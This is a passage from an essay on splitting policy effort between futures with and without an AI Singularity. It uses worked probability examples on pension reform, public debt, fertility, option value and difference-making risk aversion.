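where X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the full probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

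Suppose someone's model of AI progress gives an ordinary century a 5% chance. They are 80% confident in the model and think that, if it is wrong, an ordinary century has a 70% chance. Their overall chance of an ordinary century is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70%, or 4% + 14%, which is 18%. More than three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The ministry's late reform is now worth 7.2 units instead of 2, and a slow project has to be worth about 5.6 times as much as a safe quick one, instead of 20 times. So the advocates' factor of five is nearly right for someone with this much doubt.

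Ord and colleagues caution that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. But they have in mind an argument with a very small chance of being wrong, and 20% is not an excessive amount of doubt about a forecast that runs to 2100. They divide an argument into its background theory, the model built on it, and the calculations. Being 93% confident in each gives about 80% confidence in the whole argument. Calculations are presumably the easiest part to get right, yet Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors. For a Singularity, the theory might be that AI research can keep speeding itself up, which is the claim Thorstad disputes.

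Doubt about the model doesn't always raise the scenario's probability, because progress could be even faster than the model implies. But doubt can lower a 5% estimate only slightly, while it can raise it much more. If we have 80% confidence in the model, the overall probability is between 4% and 24%, depending on how likely the scenario is if the model is wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that Alexander's 5–10% may already include this doubt. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) makes much the same point as Ord and colleagues. Its example is an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should be that confident about the election, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion. Alexander has presumably allowed for error in his own forecast too, so adding another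 allowance would count the same doubt twice.

Readers can check their own probability of an ordinary century by working out how sure of the model they would have to be. If an ordinary century has a 70% chance when the model is wrong, a reader who gives it 5% overall can put at most a 7% chance on the model being wrong, even if the model rules out an ordinary century. For a reader who gives it 10%, the limit is about 14%. Anyone less than 93% sure of a theory about the next seventy years should therefore use a figure above 5%. This is the same calculation as the earlier mixture of fast and slow worlds, with the slow world standing for the possibility that the model is wrong.

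### What would have to happen instead

If most of the probability comes from the usual model of AI being wrong, it matters how the model is wrong. Something would have to cause a century without a Singularity, and Harris lists several ways transformative AI might fail to arrive soon. Research could hit a bottleneck or plateau, governments could regulate heavily, or states could sabotage one another's AI infrastructure. A war or another disaster could also destroy the industry.

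If AI development hits a technical wall, the future would look the most familiar. AI would keep the abilities it had reached, which might be enough to do a great deal of office work, but it would not take over scientific discovery, so training human scientists would matter again. Alexander roughly estimates from the evidence that the number of researchers has to grow about tenfold each century to keep science moving at the same speed, which a world with a stable population could not manage for long. Economic growth would slow, and pensions, public debt and immigration would be at least as difficult to manage as official projections suggest. Lizka and Ben_West mention a milder version, in which AI is a huge deal in the way the internet was. Policymakers would then have better tools and could still roughly predict the future.

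The wall would also have to stop Alexander's second route, genetic engineering for intelligence. This is slow, since children have to grow up before they can contribute, but there is time for two or three generations before 2100.

Alexander briefly considers the no-Singularity scenario in a half-joking appendix to his post. The Amish, a traditional Christian community in the United States, have about seven children per family, and their numbers double every twenty years. If that continued, there would be about 450 million Amish by 2250, slightly more than the 430 million Americans outside the fast-growing religious groups. A government that takes this scenario seriously can't just extend today's national averages, because a small group with a high birth rate can change them over such a long period.

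A deliberate halt needs different policies. Somebody has to track advanced chips, inspect data centres and punish cheating for decades. An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about even odds of lasting from 2030 to 2100. The agreement would also have to cover genetic enhancement, or Alexander's other route would stay open. Pension reform would still be useful and might help preserve the halt, because a government that can't pay its pensioners will be tempted by the growth that more powerful AI could bring. If the halt came from mutual sabotage instead of a treaty, there would be no inspectors, and protecting power grids and networks from attack would be more urgent.

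Ordinary policy would be able to do much less after a catastrophe. Alexander's figure excludes futures in which everyone dies, but includes a war that leaves survivors without chip factories. Lizka and Ben_West note that someone might expect most futures in which AI stalls to involve a large-scale nuclear war, which could derail animal advocacy as well as scientific progress. The same war could destroy the tax records and payment systems that a pension fund needs. Food reserves, seed stores, hospitals that can run without the national grid, and arms control that might have prevented the war would be far more valuable.

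Suppose a 10% chance of no Singularity consists of 5 percentage points for a technical wall, 3 for a halt and 2 for a catastrophe that people survive. The late reform works only in the first two cases, so its expected value is 40 × 0.08, or 3.2 units. A food reserve worth 200 units after the catastrophe and nothing otherwise would have an expected value of 4 units, more than the reform. If the technical wall accounted for all 10 points, the reform would be worth the full 4 units and the reserve nothing.

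## How to divide effort between the two scenarios

Giving the no-Singularity scenario its proportional weight doesn't determine how many people should work on it. A pension reform could keep all its value and still be a poor use of an official's time if they could do much more good by working on AI.

### Outweighed without being cancelled

Readers put this argument to Clatterbuck in comments on the Rethink Priorities post, which examined three ways AI might make other work useless. One reader agreed that much of that work looks about as valuable as before, but thought this was beside the point. In this reader's view, people favour AI work mainly because they think it is far more important than anything else, and that could be true even if a Singularity left every other project intact. Another reader worried that people would ask whether their present work is useless, when they should ask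 whether something else would do substantially more good.

This is the strongest remaining case for giving the no-Singularity scenario little weight, because it doesn't depend on premise 1 or premise 2. Suppose the ministry's late reform is worth the full 40 units whether or not a Singularity happens. An AI project worth 500 units with a Singularity and nothing without one would still be better at any credence in a Singularity above 8%.

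Clatterbuck replied that the post had deliberately asked a narrower question, and doubted that AI work generally outweighs everything else. Some large projects on climate or factory farming might do a huge amount of good that AI isn't well placed to do. Other projects become more valuable because of AI, such as banning a technology that would make factory farms more efficient. The reader was sceptical that AI makes many projects more valuable in this way, and pension reform doesn't seem to be one.

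Nothing in the exchange supports a figure like 500 units. That figure depends on how much is at stake and on leverage, which is how much difference additional work makes in a given scenario. Suppose a good Singularity is a million units better than a bad one. If one more official raises the chance of a good one by 1 in 10,000, the official's work is worth 100 units in the futures where a Singularity happens. If the official raises it by 1 in 100,000, the work is worth 10 units, and pension reform is the better choice. It is much easier to argue that the future of humanity is worth a million units than to show which of those two fractions is right.

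A small change in assumed leverage can reverse a decision. tlevin, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and then be 40% more effective each year until 2036. Suppose 15% of the important decisions about AI fall before 2029 and 45% fall between 2029 and 2036. The student gives up 15 points of influence and gains 40% of 45, which is 18, so the degree is worthwhile. If early work has three times the leverage, because few people are doing it yet, the student gives up 45 points to gain 18. Any multiplier above 1.2 reverses the result. tlevin took the multiplier of three from survey answers to a slightly different question and admits that it may be totally wrong.

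### A simple rule for sharing effort

If every hour of work did as much good as the one before, all the effort should go to the scenario with the higher product of probability and leverage. But people usually do the easiest and most useful work first, so later hours tend to do less good. In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many different problems, benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources spent. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same benefit, whether from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

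Most of the evidence comes from research. The United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady pace, even though the resources devoted to finding them have grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the pattern should also hold for lobbying on a range of related policies, so it is a reasonable starting point for dividing policy work between the two scenarios.

Let c be the credence in a Singularity and x the share of effort that goes to the no-Singularity scenario. Let A be what doubling the effort would be worth without a Singularity, and B what it would be worth with one. The expected benefit, apart from a constant, is

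(1 − c) × A × log₂(x) + c × B × log₂(1 − x)

The best split is the one where moving a little effort in either direction gains nothing, which happens when

(1 − c) × A / x = c × B / (1 − x)

Effort should therefore be proportional to probability times stakes. "Stakes" here means A and B, the value of doubling the effort. A scenario can be very important and still have low stakes in this sense if nobody knows how to influence it.

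If the stakes are equal, a no-Singularity scenario with a 7% chance gets 7% of the effort. If the stakes are ten times larger with a Singularity, the no-Singularity scenario gets 0.07 / (0.07 + 10 × 0.93), or about 0.7%. The table gives its share in other cases.

| Chance of no Singularity | Stakes ten times larger with a Singularity | Equal stakes | Stakes ten times larger without one |
|---|---|---|---|
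| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 34% |
| 7% | 0.7% | 7% | 43% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

If the stakes are equal, doubling the chance of no Singularity from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the share of effort that should go to that scenario. A tenfold error in estimating the stakes changes the share much more. The right-hand column may be plausible because governments know a good deal about how to fix a pension fund and very little about how to steer a Singularity, so doubling the effort might achieve more in the ordinary case.

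The split also depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns at the very start of a field and lower ones near its end, and cites a study that found a square-root pattern in new fields. With square-root returns, doubling the effort multiplies the benefit by about 1.4, and each scenario's share is proportional to the square of the product of its probability and stakes. A scenario with a 7% probability and equal stakes then gets only about 0.6% of the effort. If returns diminish faster than logarithmically, it gets more than 7%. So 7% is a sensible default for someone who knows little about the work, but someone who knows the field should adjust it.

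Some projects also have a minimum size. A ministry with ten policy staff can't produce a pension reform for the ordinary future with seven-tenths of an official, but it could assign one official or pool its staff with another ministry. The rule applies only to work whose value depends on the scenario. Delivering existing benefits to people who are already old is worth about the same in both scenarios, so a government can do that first and divide the remaining effort.

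### One person and a whole government

The proportional rule describes how a society should divide its effort, and an individual who divides their own effort the same way would usually be making a mistake. Suppose a country has 1,000 people working on long-term policy, of whom 990 plan for a future without a Singularity and ten prepare for one. Someone who thinks the stakes are equal and a Singularity has a 10% chance would want 100 people preparing for it. Dividing each scenario's probability by the number of people already working on it gives 0.1 / 10 for the Singularity and 0.9 / 990 for the ordinary future. By these estimates, one more person would do about 11 times as much good by preparing for the Singularity.

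The reverse can also happen. If 990 of the 1,000 were already working on AI, a newcomer with a credence of 93% would do about seven times as much good by planning for the 7% scenario. In either case, the newcomer should work on only one scenario, because one person's work is too small to change the returns noticeably. But the count of people working on each scenario should include everyone whose work could substitute for the newcomer's, not just the people in one office or social circle.

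In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. But people who already work on AI risk seem to be preparing strongly for that case, and Ord suspects that they neglect projects that need five years or more. Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

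Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that takes about five years to have much effect keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord had previously thought there was no time left to write another book. Many people's best option is several times better than their second best, so a 20% loss often won't change their choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI.

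The best way to divide effort also depends on a person's skills and resources. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. For reducing the risk that AI takes over, researchers who can start immediately may have the most leverage in the 2027 case, where there is too little time to train anyone else. Funders probably have more leverage in the 2035 case, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. All three futures contain very powerful AI, so the comparison doesn't cover a century without a Singularity. But skills could matter there too, and an actuary and an AI researcher who agree on every probability could still be right to do different work.

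A government can't choose its work by looking for what others have left undone, because nobody else provides things like state pensions and national defence. Its decisions are also large enough to change the returns. If all 990 people planning for the ordinary future acted on the same calculation and moved to AI at once, there would be a shortage of people working on pensions. Somebody has to track how many people are working on each scenario, and a finance ministry or cabinet office is better placed to do so than the individuals are.

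A government also can't just pick the forecast it prefers. Forethought gives the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. A minister who stopped planning for old age because experts find a Singularity credible would make the same error, except that the minister would be ignoring the safe future instead of the dangerous one.

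### When one mistake costs more than the other

The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, makes a similar point about public debt. American fiscal policy looks increasingly unsustainable by the usual measures, but very fast growth from AI could change that. Sumner doesn't think a government should set its budget on the expectation that it will "win the lottery".

An invented case shows why. Suppose budget restraint costs 1 unit in every future, through higher taxes or poorer services. If no Singularity comes, it prevents a debt crisis that would cost 20 units, and if one does come, it prevents nothing. Restraint is then worth

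20 × (1 − c) − 1

which is positive at any credence below 95%. At 90%, restraint turns out to be unnecessary nine times in ten, but it still has an expected value of 1 unit. At 99%, it loses 0.8. Buying insurance is similar, since most people who insure their house never make a large claim.

The break-even credence is 1 minus the loss restraint causes divided by the loss it prevents. If restraint prevented a loss of only 5 units, the break-even credence would be 80%. A crisis might not happen even without restraint. If the chance of one were only 50%, the expected loss would be 10 units and the break-even credence 90%.

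Sumner immediately gives the counterargument that many AI experts put the chance of winning this lottery close to 100%, and some of those who disagree expect human extinction instead of business as usual. "Neither view leaves much room to worry about the public debt," he writes. In the invented case, all these experts would be above the 95% line, because restraint would be useless whether people ended up dead or very rich.

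Sumner leans towards doubting that superintelligence is possible in the near or even medium term, but this alone doesn't put him below the line. He also describes a middle scenario, in which billions of robots with human-level intelligence do nearly all the work and everyone lives roughly as billionaires do now. Such an economy could pay off the debt without superintelligence. The relevant probability for the budget is therefore that the debt becomes irrelevant for any reason, which is higher than the probability of a Singularity.

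But restraint might also be useful after a Singularity. Governments could lose much of their revenue from wage taxes, as in the OBR's scenario, and a country with low debt would have more time to find other taxes. If restraint prevented an average loss of 1 unit in those futures, it would cover its cost there and be worthwhile at any credence in a Singularity below 100%. An average benefit of 1 unit seems more plausible than one of exactly zero, so Sumner's warning is stronger than his counterargument unless restraint costs much more than in this example.

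A birth-rate campaign can be defended in the same way, as insurance against a future without robots, only if it prevents enough of the loss to justify the resources it uses. If a campaign uses 1 unit of resources and prevents only a twentieth of a 20-unit loss, it saves at most 1 unit, so it can't produce a net gain however likely we think that future is.

China's experience gives some reason to doubt that such campaigns achieve much. Sumner points out that the Chinese birth rate was already falling steeply before the one-child policy began in 1980. It then rose, and didn't return to its 1980 level until 1993. When the policy ended in 2015, births rose slightly for two years and then fell sharply. Sumner accepts that the policy had some effect, since there is plenty of evidence of forced abortions, but its effect on total births is hard to see. The demographer Wang Feng, whom he quotes from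 the *Financial Times*, thinks the state will find it even harder to make people have more children.

Sumner can't think of a logical reason why the pessimists about fertility are wrong, and he has no idea what would happen to the birth rate in a rich world run by robots. People might have even fewer children because they had so many other amusements, or they might have large families if technology made raising children easier and parents no longer had jobs. Even with the same credence, fertility and debt could deserve quite different amounts of effort, because a parliament can reduce a deficit by passing a budget, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to raise the birth rate.

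### Waiting and keeping options open

Some problems that deserve attention can wait beyond this year. Suppose a ministry wants to rewrite a pension formula, which takes 10 units of work whenever it is done. It also wants to repair an old sewer network, which takes 10 units now and 8% more each year as the pipes decay. For simplicity, assume neither problem does any harm before the 2050s.

With a yearly hazard of 2.8%, which matches an even chance of a Singularity by 2050, there is a 75% chance that none will have come in ten years. If the ministry waits ten years to rewrite the formula, the expected cost falls from 10 units to 7.5, because it will have to do the work only if no Singularity has come. Repairing the sewers will by then cost 21.6 units, for an expected cost of 16.3. The ministry should therefore put off the formula and start on the sewers. In general, waiting reduces the expected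 cost only if the cost rises more slowly than about 3% a year, roughly the hazard.

Waiting is worth more if the forecasts become more certain in the meantime. Suppose the ministry puts the chance of a Singularity before the 2050s at 50% and will know by 2036 whether one is coming. It would then do the work in half the cases, at an average cost of 5 units for the formula and 10.8 for the sewers. Repairing the sewers now is still cheaper, but only slightly.

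Forethought warns against counting on this, because the uncertainty about AI is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are already happening, when only crude responses will be left. This matters more for AI safeguards than for pension formulas. As in the earlier example of a fast and a slow world, each year without a Singularity makes an ordinary future more likely, so a pension ministry can gradually update its estimate while it still has time to act.

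Cotton-Barratt reaches a related conclusion about threats to human survival in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). All else being equal, people should work early, and on the risks that might come early, because later risks will probably have more people working on them, and each extra person then adds less. Children now in primary school could work as officials on a pension gap in 2065, but they will be too young to help with a Singularity in 2030. A larger share of today's effort should therefore go to the Singularity than the proportional rule suggests for all effort over the century.

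Some work is hard to restart after a pause. If the ministry disbanded the team that builds its pension models, the staff would find other jobs, and training replacements might take years. Keeping the team therefore has option value, which is the value of being able to make a choice later. Suppose the team costs 2 units to keep and would make a future reform 20 units more valuable if no Singularity came. Keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of no Singularity is above 10%. At 7%, the expected gain is 1.4 units, so the ministry should disband it. But if a core of three or four people could preserve the essential knowledge for half a unit, keeping them would be worthwhile at any chance above 2.5%.

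Option value is a good reason to spend money when the ministry expects to learn something, could act on the result, and would find it slow or expensive to rebuild what it had closed. It doesn't justify keeping every programme in case it turns out to be useful. An analyst can also count option value twice. The 20 units in the example come from a better pension reform, so they are already in the total if the estimate for the reform assumes that the unit exists.

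### The wish to make a difference

Many people who followed these calculations would still not want to spend a career on a 7% scenario. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this difference-making risk aversion, and they suspect it is common among people trying to do as much good as possible. People who have it will accept a somewhat lower expected benefit in return for a better chance that their own work achieves something.

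Wanting to avoid a wasted career can support the opposite choice from ordinary caution about how the world turns out, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who wants to avoid the worst futures has extra reason to work on pensions, but the risk of wasting a career is a reason not to.

Greaves and colleagues argue that the second attitude can't come from pure benevolence. In a version of their example, a town will have 10 units of welfare if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Project A adds 10 units either way, so the town ends up with 20 or 10. Project B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the town ends up with 10 or 21. Under both projects the town has a 50% chance of ending up with 10 units, but its other possible outcome is 20 under A and 21 under B, so anyone who cares only about the town should choose B. Someone averse enough to achieving nothing will choose A,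 because B has a 50% chance of making no difference.

The aversion can still be reasonable for an individual. People may want their lives to be meaningful as well as useful, and they may work harder or learn faster when they can see results. None of this applies to a government. A retired teacher in 2070 will care about having enough to live on, not about whether the official who arranged it expected the work to be useful.

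The aversion does the most harm when several people share it. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a little harm, say a tenth of a life's worth. A risky one saves either four lives or none, and if one donor's risky project fails, the other's is certain to succeed. Each donor might prefer the safe project, but together they would then do 3.8 lives' worth of good, when two risky projects would have saved four lives for certain.

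A pensions department and an AI department are in this position if each has a project that works in only one of the two scenarios. At a credence of 50%, both should take the risk, although each will think it has an even chance of achieving nothing. At 93%, the pensions department's risky project saves only 0.28 lives on average, compared with 1.9 for the safe one, so the safe one is better for everybody. The department's officials would then be right to prefer the safe project because it saves more lives on average, not because the risky one might achieve nothing.
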